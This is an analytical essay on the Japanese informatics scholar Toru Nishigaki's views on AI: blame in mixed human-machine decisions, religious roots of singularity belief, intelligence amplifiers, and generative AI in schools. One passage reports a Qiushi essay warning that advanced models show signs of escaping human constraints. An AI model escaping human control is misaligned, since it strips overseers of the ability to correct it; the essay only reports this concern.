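Nishigaki's case about responsibility depends much less on what AI can achieve. He considers the view that people are responsible for an action if they could have chosen otherwise. On this view, a machine that follows an algorithm cannot be responsible because it had no alternative, so the blame should fall on people. To raise the question of which people, Nishigaki's *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* is the Japanese word for heart or mind) uses the example of a medical AI that gives a wrong diagnosis.

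Responsibility gets harder to assign as human and machine judgments mix. For example, a bank's program might score a loan application, a clerk might adjust the score, and a manager might refuse the loan under a policy that another program recommended. If the applicant complains, the manager can cite the policy, the clerk can cite the score, and the bank can say that the system is objective. Nishigaki adds that people on a network may not know whether they are dealing with a human, so an investor who loses money could also blame advice from a machine. He fears that a few people will use AI to satisfy their desire for control while nobody has to account for the damage.

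Nishigaki is especially worried that AI will make racial discrimination seem legitimate. In the interview with JST, Dominique Chen described a 2016 paper by two researchers in Shanghai who claimed to link criminality with photographs of faces. Critics answered that people's decisions about who is a criminal already contain social and racial bias, which the system would learn and magnify. Police who used such a system could present existing prejudice as an objective measurement.

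Yamamoto extends the argument to shopping. The economist J. K. Galbraith observed that advertising creates some of the desires that producers then satisfy. Recommendation systems select what to show customers based on their browsing history, so it is hard to tell how far a purchase reflects the customer's own judgment. This is also a problem for economists who explain markets by free and rational choice.

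The European Parliament discussed giving some robots the legal status of "electronic persons", but by Nishigaki's standards this would make matters worse, because it would give operators the scapegoat he fears. Kawashima (2019), in *Collective responsibility under AI network*, criticises the idea from the standpoint of neocybernetics and supports collective responsibility instead. Collective responsibility keeps the burden on people, though it needs a rule for dividing that burden, or each person will leave it to the others.

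Nishigaki goes too far if he means that nobody can be held responsible for a decision once its human part can't be separated from the machine's. Courts can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without finding out who freely chose what. Legislators could treat a bank's loan system the same way. His warning applies where legislators have not, and it becomes more important as machines improve, because a clerk has less reason to question a system that is usually right.

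### From a creator God to the singularity

Nishigaki then asks why transhumanism appeals so strongly to people in Europe and America. He finds its roots in monotheism, by which he mainly means Christianity with its ancient Jewish core. His argument rests on three monotheistic ideas: that a single God created the universe according to a plan of salvation; that the plan is written in *logos*, the Greek word for reason and speech, so correct reasoning leads to truth; and that a chosen few can interpret the plan.

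Nishigaki traces these ideas through history. Paul's teaching that believers will be saved opened Christianity to non-Jews, and Roman rulers adopted it because it helped keep order. In 325 the Council of Nicaea endorsed the doctrine of the Trinity, which brought God and man together in Jesus. He thinks this gave absolute authority to those who preached Jesus's words and led people to hope that humans can approach the divine. The Enlightenment turned that hope into a belief in progress through science. Calvinists added the idea that worldly success is a sign of God's favour, so the rich came to be seen as the chosen few.

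Yamamoto also reports Nishigaki's remark that a great many outstanding computer scientists, including Kurzweil and the founders of Google, are of Jewish descent, which Nishigaki uses to point to Jewish influence in the field. This is poor evidence for where transhumanism came from. We cannot infer people's beliefs from their descent, and a count of famous names proves nothing without a comparison between those who accept the singularity and those who reject it. Norbert Wiener, who founded the cybernetics on which Nishigaki builds, and Joseph Weizenbaum, one of the best-known early critics of AI, were also of Jewish descent. Much of Nishigaki's history also relies on Christian doctrines, which Jewish ancestry would not transmit. His argument does not need this claim, and claims about Jewish influence over an industry have an ugly past.

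Better evidence comes from what believers say and how it resembles older religious stories. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Judaeo-Christian expectations of the end of the world. Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Artificial Religion*, argues that Western religious culture has played a large part in shaping AI, but also points to existential hopes that people have everywhere. That addition matters because people can wish to escape death without a monotheist upbringing.

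Religious believers are divided over the singularity, and both sides have evidently drawn arguments from monotheism. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* (2026) describes lectures in which the investor Peter Thiel recast the Antichrist as a force that blocks the way to a transhumanist heaven on earth. silverjaanus's *12.1 Singularity Prepares For An IPO* reports that the Pope issued an encyclical in May 2026 that opposes transhumanism and treats ageing and death as part of being human. Religion & Liberty's *Reason and Revelation in the Singularity* discusses Harris Bor, who calls the singularity "quasi-religious" and draws on Jewish tradition to resist it.

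Interest in superintelligence also extends well beyond monotheist cultures. The Tokyo summit is weak evidence of this, because the Japanese edition of *WIRED*, an American magazine, organised it. Ishizaki and Sugiyama, of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, provide more independent evidence in *The Age of Superintelligence*, where they define superintelligence mathematically and ask what would happen to capitalism if someone achieved it safely. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". The essay warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

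Nishigaki could fairly reply that the idea reached East Asia from America, and that the essay expresses fear where transhumanists express hope. But an officially atheist party is not waiting for salvation, and the essay cites the behaviour of existing models as evidence. Religious history may explain how the idea began and why some Americans describe it in the language of heaven, but not why people with a different history now take the possibility seriously.

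Tracing the origins of the singularity hypothesis, however accurately, cannot settle whether machines will surpass us. Ishida extends the same history to all of modern science, which grew from the conviction that God had hidden simple and beautiful laws in the universe. If such an origin discredited the singularity hypothesis, it would also discredit physics. A critic of the forecast has to examine what it assumes about the world. MINT Lab's *Against the singularity hypothesis by David Thorstad in Philosophical Studies* introduces a paper in which the philosopher does this, arguing that the hypothesis relies on assumptions about growth that lack sufficient support.

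The history is more useful for understanding why people believe more than the evidence justifies, and who gains when they do. Nishigaki told JST that debates about the singularity become confused unless we consider each speaker's standpoint, which depends on social position and culture. In *AI Genron* he describes a society splitting into a few winners and many poor people, for whom the singularity serves as a new mystical story. The winners own the machines and can manipulate them in secret. If they pass off a machine as an independent mind and persuade the public to treat it as an oracle, he writes, the result will be a skilful form of religious rule for the twenty-first century. He recalls that Christianity began as a religion for the oppressed and later served as a tool for exploiting people around the world. This danger would remain even if his case against superintelligence were wrong,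 and a more capable machine would make a more convincing oracle.

### Intelligence amplifiers

Nishigaki proposes aiming for intelligence amplifiers (IA) instead of AI. The phrase goes back to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby in the 1950s. An amplifier in Nishigaki's sense strengthens people's own ability to live and leaves them to decide what matters. Yamamoto agrees completely and calls for research into how to build and introduce such systems.

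The same software can serve as an amplifier or an oracle. A diagnostic program is an amplifier if it shows a doctor a possibility she had overlooked, with the evidence for it, and she then decides. If the hospital expects her to sign whatever it prints, the program is an oracle. Which role it plays depends on whether she has the time, knowledge and authority to disagree.

Engineers can pursue this aim without first settling whether the singularity will happen. In *How should we advance the research and development of AI*, Hori sets the forecast aside and proposes design principles for research. Kukita had also suggested that advances in information technology pointed in a new direction, towards intellectual work that people and technology do together. Kukita observed that we already use computers without thinking about it and that they use us.

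The main difficulty for Nishigaki's proposal comes from his own argument that mixing human and machine judgment lets people avoid blame. An amplifier mixes them by design. The doctor would need a record of what the program advised and what she changed, and the hospital would have to accept responsibility for how it told her to use the program. Her freedom to overrule the program will also harm some patients if it is right more often than she is.

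## His 2026 book and his views on generative AI

When Nishigaki published *AI Genron* in 2018, the AI in the news recognised pictures and won board games. In May 2026 Kodansha published its successor, *AI Anthropology: Super-ethics in the Age of Generative AI* (AI人類学 生成AI時代の超倫理). Generative AI produces text, pictures or other material on request.

In its article on the book, Kodansha writes that generative AI began to attract worldwide attention at the end of 2022. It calls the spread of chatbots since then explosive and impossible to reverse, and asks whether this is a stroke of luck for humanity. The publisher promises a "third way" that neither simply affirms AI nor rejects it. Almost any writer on AI would claim as much, so what Nishigaki accepts and what he rejects are of more interest. He explained this for schools in an interview with GLOBE+ that month.

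### From AI ethics to "super-ethics"

Nishigaki also wrote about AI in two earlier books. One, reviewed by Yoneyama (2019) in *Toru NISHIGAKI. The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics*, has a subtitle about whether artificial intelligence can live in its own world, which in Nishigaki's theory amounts to whether a machine could be autonomous. The other is *AI Ethics* (2019), which he wrote with Shigeo Kawashima.

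In March of that year the Japanese government had adopted seven principles for a "human-centred AI society", which called for engineering methods to check the quality and reliability of AI and for research into its ethical and economic aspects. Sakurai, in *AIと倫理* (AI and Ethics), compares Nishigaki's approach with these principles. In Sakurai's summary, Nishigaki wants people to build social norms from their empathy for one another, rather than lay down rules for AI to obey. This follows from his view that machines are heteronomous. If a machine has no values of its own, a code of conduct for it is really a specification for its makers.

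Suppose a company sells a chatbot that imitates a customer's dead husband. A code could require the program to state that it is a machine, and engineers could test whether it does. But people can hardly judge whether the company should offer it to a woman widowed less than a month ago unless they imagine her position. Empathy is uneven, though. The schoolchildren who raised a pig felt empathy for that one named animal but not for the pigs they ordinarily ate. Norms that develop from empathy would still need some check on whom people leave out.

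The prefix *chō* in *chō-rinri*, the Japanese word for "super-ethics", can mean "super" or "beyond". In light of the 2019 book, the term suggests an ethics that goes beyond codes of conduct for machines and concerns how people want to live among them. The word "anthropology" in the title also suggests this.

### What a person can judge

Nishigaki's basic rule in the GLOBE+ interview is that people should use AI for things they can judge themselves, and keep the initiative. He approves of asking it for a forgotten Chinese character or an English spelling, or having it check English writing. In each case the user can tell, up to a point, whether the answer is sound.

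The spelling example works because recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Someone who can't recall how to write a character will often know it on sight. But a pupil who has learned no English can't tell a wrong translation from a right one. The rule therefore allows more to people who know more, which is a good reason for schools to teach a subject before they teach pupils to use the tool.

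The rule would forbid too much if applied strictly. Patients go to doctors even though they cannot judge most of what they hear, because examiners and other doctors can judge it. A reasonable version would let people rely on a machine's answer when someone competent has checked it and will take responsibility for it. That version also fits Nishigaki's worries about responsibility better than the strict one.

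### Hunger and statistics

Nishigaki is more cautious about generative AI than about other kinds of AI because of how children acquire language. When a small child says she is hungry, her words come from a bodily need. He regards this bodily reality as the basis of all language, a view that applies his idea of life information to how children begin to speak.

Nishigaki says that a language model statistically processes an enormous quantity of text and works out which word plausibly follows which. That is a fair outline. Given the words "I missed lunch and I'm", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, high for "hungry" and very low for "Tuesday". The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so it can produce the child's sentence without having missed a meal.

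Nishigaki says he deeply respects the engineering behind generative AI. But he calls it the height of folly to accept the technology uncritically and train children to use it while they are still acquiring language. He questions the value of a child learning to write accurate prompts (the instructions people give a model) quickly, since in his view the model is only doing statistics.

His conclusion about young children is stronger than this reason for it. "Only statistics" describes how a model produces a sentence and doesn't show that the sentence is useless or false. Adults also say many things without any bodily need prompting them, such as the date of a treaty they read about at school. The better argument combines his point about language with his rule about judgment. A child who is still learning what words mean has little basis for judging a fluent answer, so she is the user least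 able to keep the initiative. This argument would hold however good the models became, but would weaken as she grew older.

### The apple that says nothing

Nishigaki traces the belief that thought is information processing to Greek logic and, as in *AI Genron*, to monotheism. He answers it with "Ringo no Uta" (The Apple Song), a postwar Japanese hit. In the lyric, the apple says nothing, yet the singer understands its feelings well. Scientifically speaking, an apple has no feelings, but listeners understand the line the first time they hear it because they can understand a metaphor. Nishigaki thinks this takes imagination, and that people grow up by using it to share the feelings of others. He also thinks any education for the age of AI has to make pupils understand that a machine represents information as bits and calculates with them.

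The song no longer works as a performance test to tell people from machines, because a current model can competently explain the metaphor, including why a cheerful song about fruit might move people in a ruined country. The example still shows that a listener can draw on her own experience of longing or relief, while an explanation can be correct without drawing on any such experience.

The song also offers a warning that Nishigaki does not draw from it. Listeners who attribute feelings to a silent apple will do so much more readily with a program that replies at once and remembers their names. Everyone who sings about the apple knows that it feels nothing, but a lonely child talking to a chatbot may not be sure. The imagination he wants schools to cultivate can therefore also mislead pupils about machines, which makes his demand that they learn how the machines work more urgent.

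### Why is the ground wet?

Nishigaki describes human thinking as a long series of abductions, inferences from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it. In his example, the ground is wet in the morning. The obvious hypothesis is that it rained overnight, but somebody may have watered the ground to stop it drying out, or an underground pipe may be leaking.

Part of this reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Assume, for illustration, that rain falls on 30 nights in 100, a neighbour waters on 10 and the pipe leaks on 1, never two on the same night, and that each of them always wets the ground. Then the householder notices that the road outside is dry, which happens after only one rainy night in 100 but always after watering or a leak. Finally she learns that the neighbour was away. Multiplying each starting figure by how well the cause fits the new evidence, and rescaling to 100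 per cent, gives these results:

| Cause | Ground is wet | Road is dry | Neighbour was away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| Watering | 24% | 88% | 0% |
| Leaking pipe | 2% | 9% | 77% |

The explanation that was least likely at breakfast is now the most likely. A computer can do this calculation as well as anyone, but the calculation can only rank causes that are already in the table. If the true cause is a burst tank on a passing lorry, somebody has to think of it first. Nishigaki says that experience supports abduction, and he is more convincing here, because experience helps people think of possible causes, as when a plumber thinks of the pipe sooner than most people would.

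He then claims that abduction lets people cope with entirely new situations, and that this separates them decisively from AI, which relies only on past data. But the plumber also relies on past experience to deal with new situations. The difference would have to be that the plumber's experience comes from living rather than from a collection of records, or that the plumber can go outside and dig. The second advantage shrinks when engineers give a model cameras, instruments or a laboratory.

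### Two conjectures

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a direct test of what a system trained on past data can do. Two results from 2026 count against Nishigaki's view.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 100 points gives 180 pairs, and large grids give nearly 2*n*. Shrinking a large grid until points that were 5 apart are 1 apart gives nearly 6*n* pairs, because 3² + 4² = 5² and so each point well inside the grid has 12 neighbours at the right distance. Distances whose squares can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the gain grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

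An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Eighty years of work on the problem had not produced the arrangements the proof needed.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how it scales area near each point, is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map undoes it by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant can always be undone by another polynomial map. By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao (July 2026), in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture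 counterexample", noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

These results contradict Nishigaki's claim as far as it concerns performance on new problems, because neither answer was in the past data. Mathematicians also draw on known mathematics, so the models' use of it does not support his claim.

Nishigaki could reply that both problems were already defined. Erdős had stated one of them precisely, and the rules for a correct answer were fixed before the model began. A person whose life falls apart has no such statement to work from and must first decide what the problem is. This difference is real, and it resembles the distinction in *AI Genron* between choosing from known possibilities and facing something without precedent. But the reply would limit his claim to situations that nobody has yet defined as a problem, which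 is a much narrower claim than the one he made to GLOBE+.

His claims about meaning and the body still hold, because a proof about distances between points is no evidence that its producer needs or feels anything. The answer was worth having because Erdős and his successors cared about the question. People also remained responsible for the proof, since the nine mathematicians vouched for it. The Jacobian counterexample even fits his rule for spelling, because a reader who knows some algebra can check it without trusting the machine, although finding it was very hard.

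### From hypotheses to democracy

Nishigaki ends his argument in the interview by turning to politics. He says people form different hypotheses about the same facts because their experiences differ, and nobody knows the future. They therefore need time to gather experience and think, and they need to talk with those who disagree, look for common ground and settle on the best answer for the moment. He calls this democracy and says education should raise people who can take part in it.

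The wet ground example shows why variety helps. A gardener, a plumber and a neighbour who was awake at three in the morning will together think of more possible causes than any of them would alone. It also shows the danger in looking for common ground, because the other two may outvote a plumber who is right. Somebody can dig to check for a leak, but many political disputes have no such test, since the parties may agree on every fact and still want different things. More hypotheses will not settle whether a town should spend its money on a school or a hospital. Nishigaki's earlier proposal to balance the general benefit against individual rights through dialogue deals with that kind of conflict more directly.

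The philosopher Shannon Vallor has a related fear about AI and the future. Uehara (2026), in *AIと想像力* (AI and Imagination), says Vallor compares AI to a mirror that reflects the dominant patterns in existing data. Vallor warns that if people let that reflection guide them, they will lose the ability to improvise when a problem such as climate change requires an untried approach. Like Nishigaki, she does not reject the technology, and she hopes people can use it to plan a more humane future.

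The mathematical results count against the mirror metaphor too, if it means that AI can only repeat what already exists. Uehara's column also covers a book by Lev Manovich and Emanuele Arielli with a contrary example of how AI trained on past work might expand what people can imagine. An AI system trained on Rembrandt's pictures can produce a "new" Rembrandt, and they suggest that this may teach viewers to see the real paintings against the many others he might have made.

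Nishigaki's argument about democracy does not depend on whether AI can produce new ideas. If thirty pupils ask the same model the same question about the wet ground, they may all get the same well-written list of causes, and the class would miss the cause that only one of them would have thought of. A better model could make this worse, because its list would be harder to argue with. A teacher could ask the pupils to write down their own explanations before consulting the model, which would also give them something to judge its answer by.
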